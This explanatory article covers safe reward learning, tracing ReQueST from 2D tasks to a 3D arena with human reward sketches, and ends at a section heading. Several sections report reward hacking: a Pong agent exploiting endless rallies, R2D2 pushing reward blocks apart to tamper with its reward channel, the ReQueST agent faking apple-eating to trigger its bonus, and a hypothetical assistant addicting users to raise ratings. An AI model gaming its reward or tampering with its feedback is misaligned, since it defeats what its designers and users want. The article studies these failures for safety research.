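# Testing safe reward learning in 3D simulators with realistic physics and other agents

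## The open question and the ideas it rests on

Researchers in safe reward learning, a branch of AI safety, try to teach an agent, such as the program that steers a robot, what people want and which situations they consider dangerous, without the agent having to get into those situations. In December 2019, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and the AI laboratory DeepMind published a method of this kind called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization). In ReQueST, a person judges behaviour generated in a simulator before the agent starts work.

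Leike and Reddy (2019) announced ReQueST in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, a post on DeepMind's website. At the end of the post, they noted that they had shown ReQueST to work only in simulated domains with relatively simple dynamics (the rules by which one state of the world leads to the next). They named "3D domains with more realistic physics and other agents acting in the environment" as a direction for future work. More realistic physics mostly makes the simulator harder to build, while other agents make it harder to say what the simulator should simulate.

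### Reinforcement learning and the missing reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation (such as a camera image) and takes an action (such as a motor command). The reward is a number that measures how good the result is. The agent's policy is the rule for choosing its next action based on what it has observed and done so far. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

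Games are convenient for this because they supply a score, which most useful tasks lack. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how anyone would define "clean" or "scrambled" in those terms. A rough stand-in is easy to write, but then the agent maximises the stand-in. Researchers call the result reward hacking, meaning behaviour that scores highly but is not what the person wanted.

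The alternative is to learn the reward as well. A reward model is a network trained on human feedback to predict how good or bad a state or stretch of behaviour is, and the agent then maximises its predictions. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, described this as separating the "What?" from the "How?", because people teach the goal and reinforcement learning finds a way to reach it. The approach relies on their stated assumption that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour, as when someone who cannot do a backflip can recognise a bad one.

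A learned reward can still be hacked. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes an agent trained on the video game Pong, where human feedback stopped early in training. The agent kept exploring and reached situations that nobody had judged, where the reward model overestimated the reward. It ended up hitting the ball back and forth indefinitely, because the model scored that above winning or losing a point. The underlying problem was poor coverage. Coverage is the extent to which a dataset contains the states and actions that a learner will need to judge, and it is hard to achieve when the agent must never enter some of those states.

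### From comparisons to numbers

A person can give feedback by labelling single states as good or unsafe, or by drawing a reward sketch, a curve over a video that shows how well the agent is doing at each moment. Christiano and colleagues instead collected preferences, in which a person watches two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. They found that in some domains people could give these comparisons more easily than absolute scores.

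To get from preferences to rewards they used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. Add up the predicted rewards over each clip and call the sums R₁ and R₂. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is then

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the sums are 2 and 1, this gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Only the difference matters, so sums of 12 and 11 also give about 73%. The Elo system in chess works the same way, estimating who will win from the gap between two players' ratings.

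Training compares these predictions with the answers people gave. The penalty for each answer is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if the person picks the second. If people keep picking the second clip, training moves the two sums closer together and eventually reverses their order. To allow for human error, Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random, however obvious the choice. This lowers the 73% to 71% and caps predictions at 95%, no matter how large the gap in reward.

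*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) still describes the formula as the common way to connect preferences with rewards. The formula's main weakness for safety is the data it needs, because a reward model can learn from comparisons that a state is unsafe only if that state, or one much like it, appears in the clips.

### Learning about danger without meeting it

An agent that learns by trial and error normally finds out about a danger by running into it. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that drives a car near a cliff and learns to avoid the edge only by going over it. Safe exploration is the problem of learning which states are unsafe without entering them. An unsafe state is one that the person wants the agent never to enter, during training or afterwards.

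Engineers can often write the safety rule for a narrow machine by hand. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a robot helicopter with a fixed routine that overrides the learned policy and gains height whenever the helicopter is too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, so it is unlikely to work for an agent that runs a power grid.

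Leike and Reddy took on what they called the hardest version of the problem, in which the agent starts out knowing neither how the environment works nor where the unsafe states are. It can learn about danger only from a person. Earlier methods for learning from people did not help much, because they asked the person to judge what the agent had already done, so the agent had to enter an unsafe state before the person could warn against it.

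The obvious solution is to let the agent make its mistakes in a simulator. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists this as an option, with the caveat that simulators cannot perfectly capture many complex situations, so some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary.

### Written simulators, learned simulators and planning

A physics engine, such as the MuJoCo engine many robotics researchers use, is a hand-written program that computes motion and contact from equations. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) lists the main properties that hold by construction in such a program: energy and momentum are conserved, solid objects do not pass through each other, and friction forces stay within physical limits. The drawback is that somebody first has to specify the shapes, masses and surfaces in the scene.

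A learned simulator, also called a dynamics model or a world model, is a network that predicts what happens next from past observations and actions. It needs recordings instead of equations, which makes it attractive for scenes that are impractical to model by hand, such as a cluttered kitchen. But it offers none of those guarantees unless its designers build them in, and few have tried. *From Generation to Simulation* surveys 200 papers on world models, of which only 34 make physics a principal contribution.

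Mistakes in a learned simulator are also worse than their average size suggests, because an agent that trains inside one tends to find them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a 2018 experiment by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who trained a small controller entirely inside a learned simulator of the video game Doom, where it achieved a high score. But an agent trained this way can easily find a policy that looks good in the simulator and fails in the actual game, usually because it visits states far from the training data. This is the same failure as in Pong, except that the mistake is in the simulator instead of the reward model. A method like ReQueST can learn both a simulator and a reward model, so it can fail in either way.

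Given a simulator and a reward model, the agent still has to choose actions. Model-predictive control (MPC) does this by planning. The program simulates many action sequences, scores each by its total predicted reward, executes the start of the best one, observes where the world has really got to, and plans again. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, the paper behind the DeepMind post, wrote the rule as choosing the first action a₀ that achieves the maximum of

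R̂(s₀, a₀) + R̂(s₁, a₁) + … + R̂(s_H, a_H)

where R̂ is the reward model, s₀ is the present state, the later states are the simulator's predictions, and H is how many steps ahead the planner looks. The maximum runs over the later actions too, so the first action gets credit for what it makes possible.

Rahtz and colleagues used a cruder search. Their planner simulated 128 random action sequences of 100 steps each, executed the first 50 actions of the best one, and then replanned. In their environment, 50 steps take a little under a second.

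Planning is attractive for safety because a planner can use a simulator to reject actions that would land it in the ditch, whereas an agent without a simulator has to land there to learn to avoid it. This works only if the simulator predicts the ditch and the reward model gives it a low score.

### What realistic physics adds

In the simplest ReQueST task, a point moves on a plane. Its next position is its current position plus the chosen velocity, with a little random noise. Reddy and colleagues wrote that rule by hand in one line, but it is harder to write rules for how physical objects move.

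When objects touch, a tiny error in predicted position can change the outcome completely. A gripper that closes slightly off centre, for example, may knock a cup over instead of lifting it. Whether the cup slides depends on friction, which in turn depends on surface properties that a camera image may not show. Objects that bend, like cloth, have shapes that a short list of coordinates can't describe, and if an agent breaks something, no later action can undo the mistake. An agent with a camera on its body also can't see what is behind it or around the corner, so a simulator that predicts images has to carry that information forward from earlier frames or make something up.

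Breakage is a particularly hard problem for reward learning. Rahtz and colleagues describe a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The switch from safe to unsafe is almost instantaneous, but their method relies to some extent on near-unsafe states, such as being close to the edge of a cliff, that signal danger in time for the agent to avoid it. They suggest collecting data with plastic cups and hoping that the simulator generalises to porcelain. It might do so for the falling, but the plastic-cup data would contain no examples of shattering.

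The person giving feedback also depends on the physics. If the simulated video is too blurred to show whether the cup is slipping, their judgement is of little use.

### What other agents add

Suppose that one other agent shares the environment. Write s for the current state, a for the learning agent's action, b for the other agent's action and s′ for the next state. Physics determines T(s′ | s, a, b), the probability of each next state given both actions. A single-agent simulator has no place for b. It predicts from s and a alone, so what it learns is an average over whatever the other agent tended to do:

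P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_other(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

The sum runs over every action the other agent can take, and π_other(b | s) is the probability that it takes action b in state s. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024) give the same formula for any number of other agents in *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

For example, a robot might drive through a doorway towards a person and hit them unless they step aside. During data collection people step aside nine times in ten, so the simulator learns to predict a 10% risk of collision. That prediction is correct as long as people keep stepping aside that often. If they later tire of the robot and step aside only four times in ten, the real risk rises to 60%, but the simulator still predicts 10%.

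The formula averages over the policy the other agents followed when the data was collected. When that policy changes, the formula fails because the same state and action now lead to different outcomes. New data corrects the average only until the policy changes again, and a learner that sees only s, a and s′ cannot tell whether the physics or the policy has changed.

*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) calls this by its usual name, the moving target problem. Not all agents cause it. Kim, Liu and colleagues explain in *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that other agents whose policies stay fixed are effectively part of the environment. This includes scripted agents, which follow a fixed rule. It also includes reactive agents, which respond to what the learning agent does (as other road users do), provided that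 they keep responding in the same way and the state includes whatever they respond to. Learning agents can't be treated as part of the environment in this way because their behaviour changes over time. Treating reactive agents this way can also fail, if people respond to a robot differently from how they responded to the human who steered it during data collection.

Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, call the mixture of the two causes "policy-physics entanglement" and show it in a very small experiment. They doubled the payoffs in rock-paper-scissors for every round in which somebody plays paper, then trained two models to predict the result. The model that received both players' actions learned the payoffs perfectly, while the one that received only its own player's action became worse during training than it had been at its random starting point. Their remedy is to train the simulator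 on both actions, so that it in effect learns T instead of P. In a game, the opponent's moves are on record, but with passers-by in a corridor, someone would first have to decide what counts as an action and then extract it from video. A simulator that has learned T also still needs a separate, up-to-date guess at what the others will do.

Other agents also complicate the feedback. Whether a robot in a doorway is in an unsafe state depends on what the person in front of it is about to do, so a clip made for a human judge has to show believable people as well as believable objects. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected interaction between people and AI to be so hard to simulate that developers would shift towards training in the real world, where mistakes during learning do actual damage.

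### What a test has to supply

Any test of the step that Leike and Reddy proposed needs four parts: a simulator, human feedback, a planner or policy, and a count of safety violations. The simulator, whether written or learned, has to model contact and other agents well enough that hypothetical behaviours resemble something that could happen. A hypothetical behaviour is a sequence of states generated in the simulator to get a person's feedback on it. The feedback should come from people at some point, because the 2019 experiments used programs instead, and a program that reads off the true reward doesn't make the mistakes a person might make when judging a blurry clip. The planner or policy has to act on the learned reward outside the simulator in which people gave their feedback.

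A safety violation is a single entry into an unsafe state, either in the real environment or in the environment that stands in for it. Ray and colleagues recommend counting violations over the whole of training, because an agent that is safe at the end may have crashed hundreds of times before then. Rahtz and colleagues also counted violations by people, so when a contractor fell off the edge while recording data for the simulator, they included the fall in ReQueST's total.

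## ReQueST in two-dimensional tasks, 2019

Reddy and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2020, tested ReQueST on a point moving around a square and on Car Racing, a video game seen from above. They also used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, for a task without movement. None of the three tasks is three-dimensional or includes another agent.

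### From recordings to a working agent

ReQueST needs a generative model made up of a simulator and a part that produces plausible starting states. Both parts normally learn from off-policy data, meaning recordings of behaviour other than the agent's own, such as random trajectories or safe expert demonstrations. The recordings don't need to contain rewards.

Together, the two parts assign a probability to any trajectory τ, which is a sequence of states and actions:

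p(τ) = p(s₀) · p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

If the chosen velocity points left and the point moves right, that step has a very low probability, and so does the whole trajectory.

The program then looks for a trajectory worth asking about. It searches for the τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J estimates how informative the person's answer would be, and log p(τ) measures how realistic the trajectory is. The designers choose λ, which sets the weight of realism relative to informativeness.

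The program uses gradients to search. It starts with a rough trajectory, computes how a small change to each action or state would alter the total, makes the changes that raise it, and repeats. This is the "trajectory optimization" in the method's name. A simpler method would pick the most useful clip from existing recordings, but it can't generate a question about the trap if no recording shows it.

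The person watches the resulting clip and labels every transition (a state, an action and the state that follows) as good, unsafe or neutral. These labels go to an ensemble, a group of networks that all learn the same classification task. Each network outputs a probability for each label, and the designers fix what each label is worth. With the probabilities averaged over the ensemble, the predicted reward is

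R̂ = P(good) · R_good + P(unsafe) · R_unsafe + P(neutral) · R_neutral

Suppose a good transition earns a reward of 1, an unsafe one −10 and a neutral one 0. A transition with a 50% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe then has a predicted reward of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so a planner will avoid it if it can stay put for a reward of 0. If the chance of being unsafe is only 2%, the predicted reward is 0.3, and the planner will choose the transition. ReQueST penalizes unsafe transitions but doesn't rule them out, so the agent will sometimes make them if the designers set the penalty too low.

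Synthesis, labelling and retraining repeat until the person is satisfied with the reward model. The deployed agent then uses MPC to plan with the same simulator that produced the clips.

### Four reasons to ask about a clip

Ideally, J would be the value of information, which is roughly how much the answer would improve the agent's performance. Calculating this takes too much computation, so Reddy and colleagues use four proxies and synthesise clips for each.

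One objective is uncertainty, measured by how much the networks in the ensemble disagree. The score is the average KL divergence (a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another) between each network's prediction and the ensemble's average. If one network gives a transition a 90% chance of being unsafe and a 10% chance of being neutral, and another gives the reverse, the average is 50–50 and the score is 0.37. If both networks give 50–50, the average is the same but the score is zero. The objective therefore favours transitions where the networks have generalised differently from the same labels, because another label is most likely to be informative there, and skips those that are merely ambiguous.

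Disagreement can't reveal a mistake that all the networks share, such as overrating the endless Pong rallies described earlier. Maximising predicted reward addresses this by showing the person the behaviour that the current reward model ranks highest. If that behaviour is a pointless rally, the person can label it neutral before any agent has learned to exploit the mistake.

Minimising predicted reward produces examples of danger, which recordings of careful behaviour tend to lack. It can also expose false alarms, because if the clip with the lowest predicted reward is harmless, the person's labels correct an error that might have kept the agent away from useful areas.

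All three of these objectives depend on the reward model's predictions. If every network confidently predicts that an unexplored area is neutral, these objectives are unlikely to produce trajectories that go there. The novelty objective ignores predicted reward and favours trajectories far from those the person has already labelled.

Reddy and colleagues also varied which of the four objectives the program used. Each one's usefulness depended on the domain and on how much data the program had collected, so there is no general rule for dropping any of them. Rahtz and colleagues nevertheless used only the high- and low-reward queries in their later 3D version.

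### The trap and the racetrack

In the navigation task, the agent must reach a goal region near the lower left of the square and avoid a trap region near the upper right. During training it starts at the lower left corner, (0, 0). In the test it starts at the upper right corner, (1, 1), near the trap.

Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two baselines adapted from earlier work. One uses labels on random trajectories, and the other uses labels on trajectories that maximise the current predicted reward. Both collect these trajectories by acting in the training environment. Leike and Reddy explain that an agent starting at the lower left finds the goal immediately and then stops exploring, so it is unlikely to discover the trap. Maps of predicted reward show that ReQueST's reward model traced the edges of both regions, while the baselines missed the trap and extended the goal beyond its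 true boundary.

ReQueST's reward model recognised 100% of the unsafe states, and the agent that used it never crashed. The agents trained with the baselines failed 75% of the time. In Leike and Reddy's chart, the ReQueST agent's success rate varies between roughly 60% and 80%, so in the other episodes it avoided the trap but didn't reach the goal.

The Car Racing task tested whether ReQueST could handle images. The agent has to visit as many patches of road as possible and stay off the grass. One network, a variational autoencoder, compresses each image into a short list of numbers and can turn such a list back into an image. A second network with a memory, an LSTM, predicts how the list changes from step to step. ReQueST's reward peaked near 1,700, while the baselines stayed below 1,000. Reddy and colleagues report that ReQueST's final performance was at least twice that of the baselines.

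Car Racing is a weaker test of safety than the navigation task, though. Grass borders the whole track, so a car driving at random eventually runs onto it, and the baselines easily collected examples of this. In the navigation task, nothing led the baselines to the unsafe area.

### Realistic clips or informative ones

The navigation task makes it easy to see what λ does. The simulator there predicts that a point at s with chosen velocity a will land at s + a, give or take Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. For a single step, leaving out a constant, this gives

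log p(s′ | s, a) = −|s′ − (s + a)|² / 2σ²

This penalises the gap between where the point lands and where the action should have taken it. If σ is 0.05 and the point in a clip lands half the square's width from where it should, the penalty is 0.25 / 0.005 = 50, which the program multiplies by λ. At λ = 0.01, the weighted penalty is 0.5, so the optimiser will include this impossible jump whenever it raises J by more than 0.5. At λ = 1, the weighted penalty is 50, and the jump will rarely raise J enough to outweigh it.

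When λ is infinite, no gap is allowed, so the program adjusts only the actions and the simulator computes the states that follow. Engineers call this shooting, because it is like aiming a cannon and seeing where the ball lands.

Reddy and colleagues tried different values of λ and found that unrealistic queries helped in the navigation task. Each query was a single transition, so with a low λ the program could put the point in the trap without finding a route to it. This didn't make the labels less accurate, because every position in the square is valid and whether it lies inside the trap doesn't depend on how the point got there.

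In Car Racing, only feasible queries worked. Each state there is an image compressed into a list of numbers, and many such lists don't correspond to any picture of a car on a road. When the optimiser could set the states freely, it produced clips that Reddy and colleagues called "incomprehensible".

Even clips that a viewer can follow may be of little use. On their project page, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues show Car Racing clips at two settings. With the method tuned for realism, the car drives down the road and takes a turn in the clip that maximises reward, drives to the edge of the road and slows down in the clip that maximises uncertainty, and stays still in the novelty clip. With the method tuned for information, most of the clips show a more extreme version of the same behaviour, but in the novelty clip the car heads for the white void at the edge of the map, where labels teach the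 reward model little about driving.

### What this implies for richer scenes

A first-person view of a 3D room is more like Car Racing than like a point in a square, because it is an image and most arbitrary changes to it produce a view that could not exist. That favours a high λ, and Rahtz and colleagues did optimise only the actions in their 3D version.

Later work on planning with learned simulators helps explain what goes wrong at lower values. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, 2026) studied planners that adjust states as well as actions, with a squared penalty for breaking the simulator's predictions, the same kind used in the navigation task. It found that such a planner can settle on a path that goes straight through a barrier, and that with simulators that work from images, a tiny change to a state far from the goal could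 make the network predict arrival in one step with the action set to zero. Image classifiers have the same weakness, since changes too small for a person to notice can completely alter their output.

To fix this, they stop the optimiser from using gradients that pass through the simulator's state input, but keep the gradients for actions. They also add random noise to the states, and occasionally run the whole action sequence through the simulator and correct it. The last step matters because they prove that an objective that ignores the state gradients altogether can't also guarantee that its best solutions obey the simulator's dynamics.

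Even with an infinite λ, a clip that is feasible in the simulator may be impossible in the real environment. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, used gradients to adjust only the actions and measured the results on 50 new trajectories in a simulated maze. The plans got steadily closer to the goal in the learned simulator but not in the actual maze. A planner that sampled many action sequences and refined the best ones showed almost no such gap. This suggests that gradient search, which ReQueST uses to create its queries, is particularly good at finding a simulator's mistakes.

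Agrawal and colleagues tried two ways to close the gap. The first was to carry out the planner's actions in the true environment and retrain the simulator on the results. This didn't improve gradient-based planning, and a safe learner couldn't do it anyway because it must avoid carrying out untested plans. The second was to make small changes to the recorded states and actions, chosen to cause the largest prediction errors, and train the simulator to predict correctly despite them. This required no new interaction with the environment, and gradient-based planning then matched or beat the sampling planner in a tenth of the time.

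The harm a simulator error does in ReQueST depends on the query. If a low-reward clip has faulty physics but still shows a recognisable crash, the person can label it unsafe, and the reward model gets a correct label. Errors in high-reward clips are more worrying. Suppose the simulator lets a car pass through a barrier onto a new stretch of road, and the image is too blurred for the person to notice. They correctly label the new road as good, but the label doesn't fix the simulator, so after deployment the planner can choose the same route and drive the real car into the barrier. Asking more questions about rewards won't solve this, however well the program chooses them.

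Other agents would make λ even harder to choose. Their positions are part of the state, so an optimiser that can adjust states can move them too. The easiest way to lower the predicted reward might be to make a pedestrian jump in front of the car, and such a clip gives little information about which of the car's own actions are dangerous. With an infinite λ, the optimiser controls only the car, and the pedestrian does whatever the simulator predicts. The clip is then only as believable as that prediction, which may be an average of how pedestrians behaved in the recordings.

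### Where the experiments were easier than the real problem

ReQueST achieved its perfect safety record in the navigation task using a hand-written simulator, so it had no physics to learn. The result is good evidence that its queries can find an unvisited trap when the simulator is accurate, but it doesn't show how the method performs with an inaccurate one.

In Car Racing, the simulator was learned from random exploration, which Reddy and colleagues acknowledge may itself visit unsafe states. If a car runs onto the grass while collecting data, that counts as a safety violation under the rule that Ray and colleagues recommend. The 2019 experiments show that the reward model can learn about danger without further visits to unsafe states, but they leave open whether the simulator can be learned safely. Safe expert demonstrations would avoid the violations, but the simulator would then have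 to predict what happens in states that its data doesn't contain.

A program produced the labels in all the experiments, according to the page for the released code, *ReQueST*. This is a fairly small simplification for navigation, because a label depends on whether a position lies inside a region, but it matters more for Car Racing. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) argues that a reward function written for the real game can't replace human feedback on clips from a learned simulator, because it doesn't correspond to what the simulator generates. The real game records the car's exact position, while a generated clip is only a prediction.

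Using a program in place of a human judge also hides how long the human would have to wait for each clip. In their own Car Racing experiments, Kazantzidis and colleagues found that ReQueST took more than three minutes to compute each 50-step clip.

ReQueST had much of its advantage because the agent started from a different distribution of states in the test than in training. When the two distributions were the same, ReQueST did no better than the baselines in either the navigation or the MNIST task. The original comparison is still fair, because safe exploration is about dangers that training never reaches. But the large margin in navigation applies to that situation, and a designer whose agent will only meet familiar states may gain nothing from synthesising queries.

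Car Racing is the exception, because ReQueST beat the baselines there without any shift. A plausible explanation is that a car driving at random, or with a half-trained reward model, rarely gets far along the track, so the baselines collect few examples of good driving. If so, ReQueST's advantage came from better coverage of the road and had little to do with finding hidden dangers.

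## ReQueST in a 3D world with human feedback, 2022

Rahtz and colleagues dropped two of the simplifications in the 2019 experiments. They put ReQueST in a three-dimensional arena that the agent sees in first person, and they got all their training data from paid contractors, whereas the 2019 team had used a program to supply the labels. They wanted to know whether a network could predict images well enough for people to judge the clips, and whether the method would need an impractical amount of human work. The amount of work was practical and people could judge the clips, but the clips were only just good enough, and many of the agent's mistakes came from their limited quality.

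### The arena and its dangers

The arena runs in Unity, a game engine. Two apples lie in the open and a third sits behind a gate, which opens when the agent steps on a button. The agent eats an apple by moving close to it. It sees colour images of 96 by 72 pixels and has two controls, one for moving forwards or backwards and one for turning. An episode ends when the agent eats the apple behind the gate or after 900 steps, which is about 15 seconds. The apples' positions and the colours of the walls and floor vary between episodes.

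The arena in the cliff-edge variant has no walls, so the agent can fall off, which counts as a safety violation and ends the episode. Rahtz and colleagues built each variant in three sizes. The apples are equally far from the agent's starting point in all three, so a larger arena leaves more room for error.

The dangerous-blocks variant is about reward tampering, where an agent interferes with the process used to measure its performance. Most reinforcement learning experiments rule this out by design, because the agent's actions can't affect the channel that delivers its reward. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) argued that this is unrealistic for many important uses, especially when the feedback comes from people. Their example is a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. If it gets the user addicted to games, the user becomes easier to predict and please,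 and the ratings go up.

Rahtz and colleagues borrowed the design of REALab, Kumar and colleagues' simulation platform, which turns the reward channel into a physical object. Two red blocks stand in the arena, and the distance between them encodes the reward. A distance of one metre encodes a reward of 0. To send a reward of r, the environment moves one of the blocks, the offset block, r metres further away. If the agent bumps into the offset block, the environment corrects the block's position on the next step. If the agent moves the other block, the base block, the readings are wrong for the rest of the episode, because the environment keeps placing the offset block relative to the base block's original position.

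An agent that maximises the reading has a strong incentive to do this. If it pushes the base block half a metre away from the offset block with 600 steps left, it collects an extra 0.5 on each step, or 300 in all, while the three apples together are worth 3. Rahtz and colleagues counted any contact with either block as a safety violation.

### From exploration to a planner

Nearly all the human work went into the simulator.

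| Stage | Human work | Data | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring the arena, to train the simulator | 20 people, 160 hours in total | 15,000 trajectories, about 10 million frames | 8 GPUs for about 2 weeks |
| First round of reward sketches | 1 person, 8 hours | 500 sketches | 1 GPU for about an hour |
| Second round of reward sketches | 1 person, 2 hours | 200 sketches | 1 GPU for about an hour |
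| Running the finished agent | None | One episode of about 15 seconds | 50 machines for about 15 minutes |

The contractors were asked to explore, and eating apples was optional. They were supposed to visit every part of the arena, look at things from many angles, walk backwards, sometimes spend most of an episode turning round, and be as careful as possible about the edge or the blocks. Keyboard commands are all-or-nothing, so the software randomly varied how far each key press moved the agent to give the simulator examples of gentler movements. The work was monotonous, and some contractors spent episodes standing still or walking in a straight line, which is bad for coverage. During one round of feedback, contractors also reported mild motion sickness from the lag in the interface.

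The simulator has 50 million parameters and consists of three networks. The encoder E turns the images seen so far into a list of numbers, the latent state. The next-state network M updates that list for each action, and the decoder F turns it back into an image:

l₀ = E(o₁, …, o_t),  l_k = M(l_{k−1}, a_k),  ô_{t+k} = F(l_k)

Here o is a real image, ô a predicted one, a an action and l a latent state. Training compares the predicted images with the recorded ones pixel by pixel, up to 150 steps ahead. This long horizon helps keep long rollouts coherent, because a network trained only on the next frame never has to predict from its own earlier errors.

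Rahtz and colleagues collected feedback as reward sketches, which Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) had introduced for robot arms in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*. A contractor watched a 50-step clip from the simulator and drew a curve on a scale from −10 to 10, which was rescaled to −1 to 1 for the reward model. The curve should be at 0 when no apple is in view, rise to 2.5 for a distant apple and reach 10 for one very close by. If the agent gets too close to the edge or a block, the curve should drop to −10 with no intermediate values.

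Contractors also had to draw a reward of 0 whenever the picture was too blurred to make out. This is a doubtful rule for a safety method. If one plan leads to a visible edge and the picture blurs in another, the planner will choose the blurred one, which may also lead to an edge.

The first 500 clips showed random actions. For the other 200, the program searched for actions that gave the highest or lowest predicted reward, 100 of each. The reward model is a small network that scores one image at a time.

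Because the curve rises as the agent approaches an apple, the best strategy under the reward model alone would be to stand next to an apple and never eat it. Rahtz and colleagues therefore added a hand-coded bonus. The agent gets 100 points whenever the predicted reward reaches 0.7 and then falls to 0.1 or below within 15 steps, as it should when the agent eats an apple and the apple disappears. The planner discounts rewards by 1% per step, so standing next to an apple for a full 100-step plan is worth about 63 points, while eating it immediately is worth nearly 100.

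By the same arithmetic, ten steps beside a red block subtract at most 10 from the total reward, while eating an apple 50 steps from now adds about 60. A planner that maximizes the total will therefore pass close to the block to reach the apple. The contractors' instructions ranked avoiding the blocks above eating apples, but the bonus reverses that order.

The bonus has no gradient for an optimiser to follow, so the deployed agent chooses its actions by the random search described earlier. Each candidate plan turns in one direction for a random number of steps and then goes straight ahead, so no plan includes backing away. A full episode takes 18 rounds of planning. Each round takes about 50 seconds of computing for 0.8 seconds of movement, and the arena is paused during the computing.

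### Fewer falls and fewer apples

Rahtz and colleagues compared ReQueST with R2D2, a standard model-free algorithm, which learns by acting in the environment without a simulator to plan with. In the cliff-edge arenas, R2D2 learned to eat all three apples, but even in its best case it fell more than 900 times while learning. ReQueST trained an agent with 3 to 20 times fewer violations, and that agent ate two apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell in about half of its episodes.

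Contractors' mistakes caused all of the violations during ReQueST's training, and the deployed agent committed very few. Rahtz and colleagues say they didn't try very hard to prevent contractors from falling, and they expect that incentives to be careful would bring the number of violations close to zero. This is plausible, but a fall in the arena had no consequences for the contractors. People steering a real vehicle near a real drop would take more care and would probably keep further away from it, which would leave less footage for training the simulator in the places where its accuracy matters most.

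R2D2 is also a weak baseline for safety, because it isn't a safety method. Its penalty for a fall was 1, the same size as the reward for an apple, and when Rahtz and colleagues tried penalties of 5 and 10, it failed to learn the task. Other algorithms explicitly limit violations. Rahtz and colleagues say that one with a learned constraint would make an "invaluable comparison", but they didn't run one. The factor of 3 to 20 is therefore the gain over ordinary trial and error.

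In the dangerous-blocks arenas, R2D2 barely ate any apples. It pushed the blocks as far apart as it could, which held the reward at its maximum for the rest of the episode, so eating apples no longer changed it. ReQueST was the only method that could do the task. It committed more violations here than at the cliff edge, which Rahtz and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of avoiding the blocks in the smaller arenas. The size of the bonus may also have contributed.

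ReQueST's agent had no incentive to move the blocks, because its reward came from the reward model, not the blocks. The contractors' sketches also travelled outside the arena, where the agent could not affect them. The result is good evidence that finishing the reward model before deployment removes that incentive. It provides little evidence about the personal assistant in REALab, which can influence the people who give the feedback.

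Rahtz and colleagues also tested the type of feedback by rerunning the pipeline with the 2019 labels (good, unsafe and neutral) in place of sketches. The agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating anything, so the reward model had few examples of success to learn from. A sketch is informative even if the agent never reaches the apple, because the curve rises as the agent approaches it.

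Performance levelled off at around 250 sketches, so more wouldn't have helped much. But when Rahtz and colleagues trained copies of the simulator on up to 100,000 trajectories of random movement, the prediction error fell smoothly as the dataset grew. At the contractors' pace, collecting 100,000 trajectories would take more than 1,000 hours. Even the copy trained on the most data showed some of the visual faults, so the researchers suspect that the network's design is the bottleneck.

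### What went wrong inside the agent

Apples faded in and out as the agent moved around in the simulator, and in long rollouts the scene sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. Training on pixel errors may be part of the cause. If a network can't determine which of two places an apple is in, the prediction with the smallest squared error is an average of the two images, with a faint apple in each place.

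The reward model's predictions fluctuated when the apples did. Sometimes the predicted reward didn't rise steadily as the agent approached an apple, or its value wasn't exactly right and the bonus didn't trigger. Rahtz and colleagues could diagnose these failures by examining the plans the agent had rejected. In one episode, the agent turned its back on an apple in plain view. One of its candidate plans had led to the apple, but the reward model hadn't responded to the apple.

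Another problem was that the simulator put blocks in arbitrary places if the first frame of an episode didn't show the red blocks. Rahtz and colleagues avoided this by starting the agent only where it could see the red blocks. That is reasonable in an experiment, but a robot in a house will often start with some hazards behind it.

The agent also found a way to hack the bonus. It walked up to an apple, which raised the predicted reward above 0.7, and then turned sharply away, which made the reward drop as if it had eaten the apple. Then it looked back and repeated the trick. ReQueST's high-reward clips are meant to expose such tricks before deployment, but they couldn't here because the search for those clips maximised only the reward model's output, without the bonus. Even if a contractor had seen the trick and drawn a low curve, that feedback could not have changed the bonus rule.

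The bonus was meant to compensate for the reward model's lack of memory. When an apple is eaten, it is there one moment and gone the next, and no single image shows that change. Rahtz and colleagues conclude that designers should consider carefully at the start whether a reward model without memory will be enough. They also found that sketches work poorly for tasks with several stages. Either the curve starts again at each stage and something else has to link the stages, or the person has to remember everything that has happened so far in the episode.

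As with eating an apple, many dangers can't be identified from the current image alone. For example, whether it is safe to lift a pan may depend on whether someone switched the hob off a minute ago.

### Checking the agent before deployment

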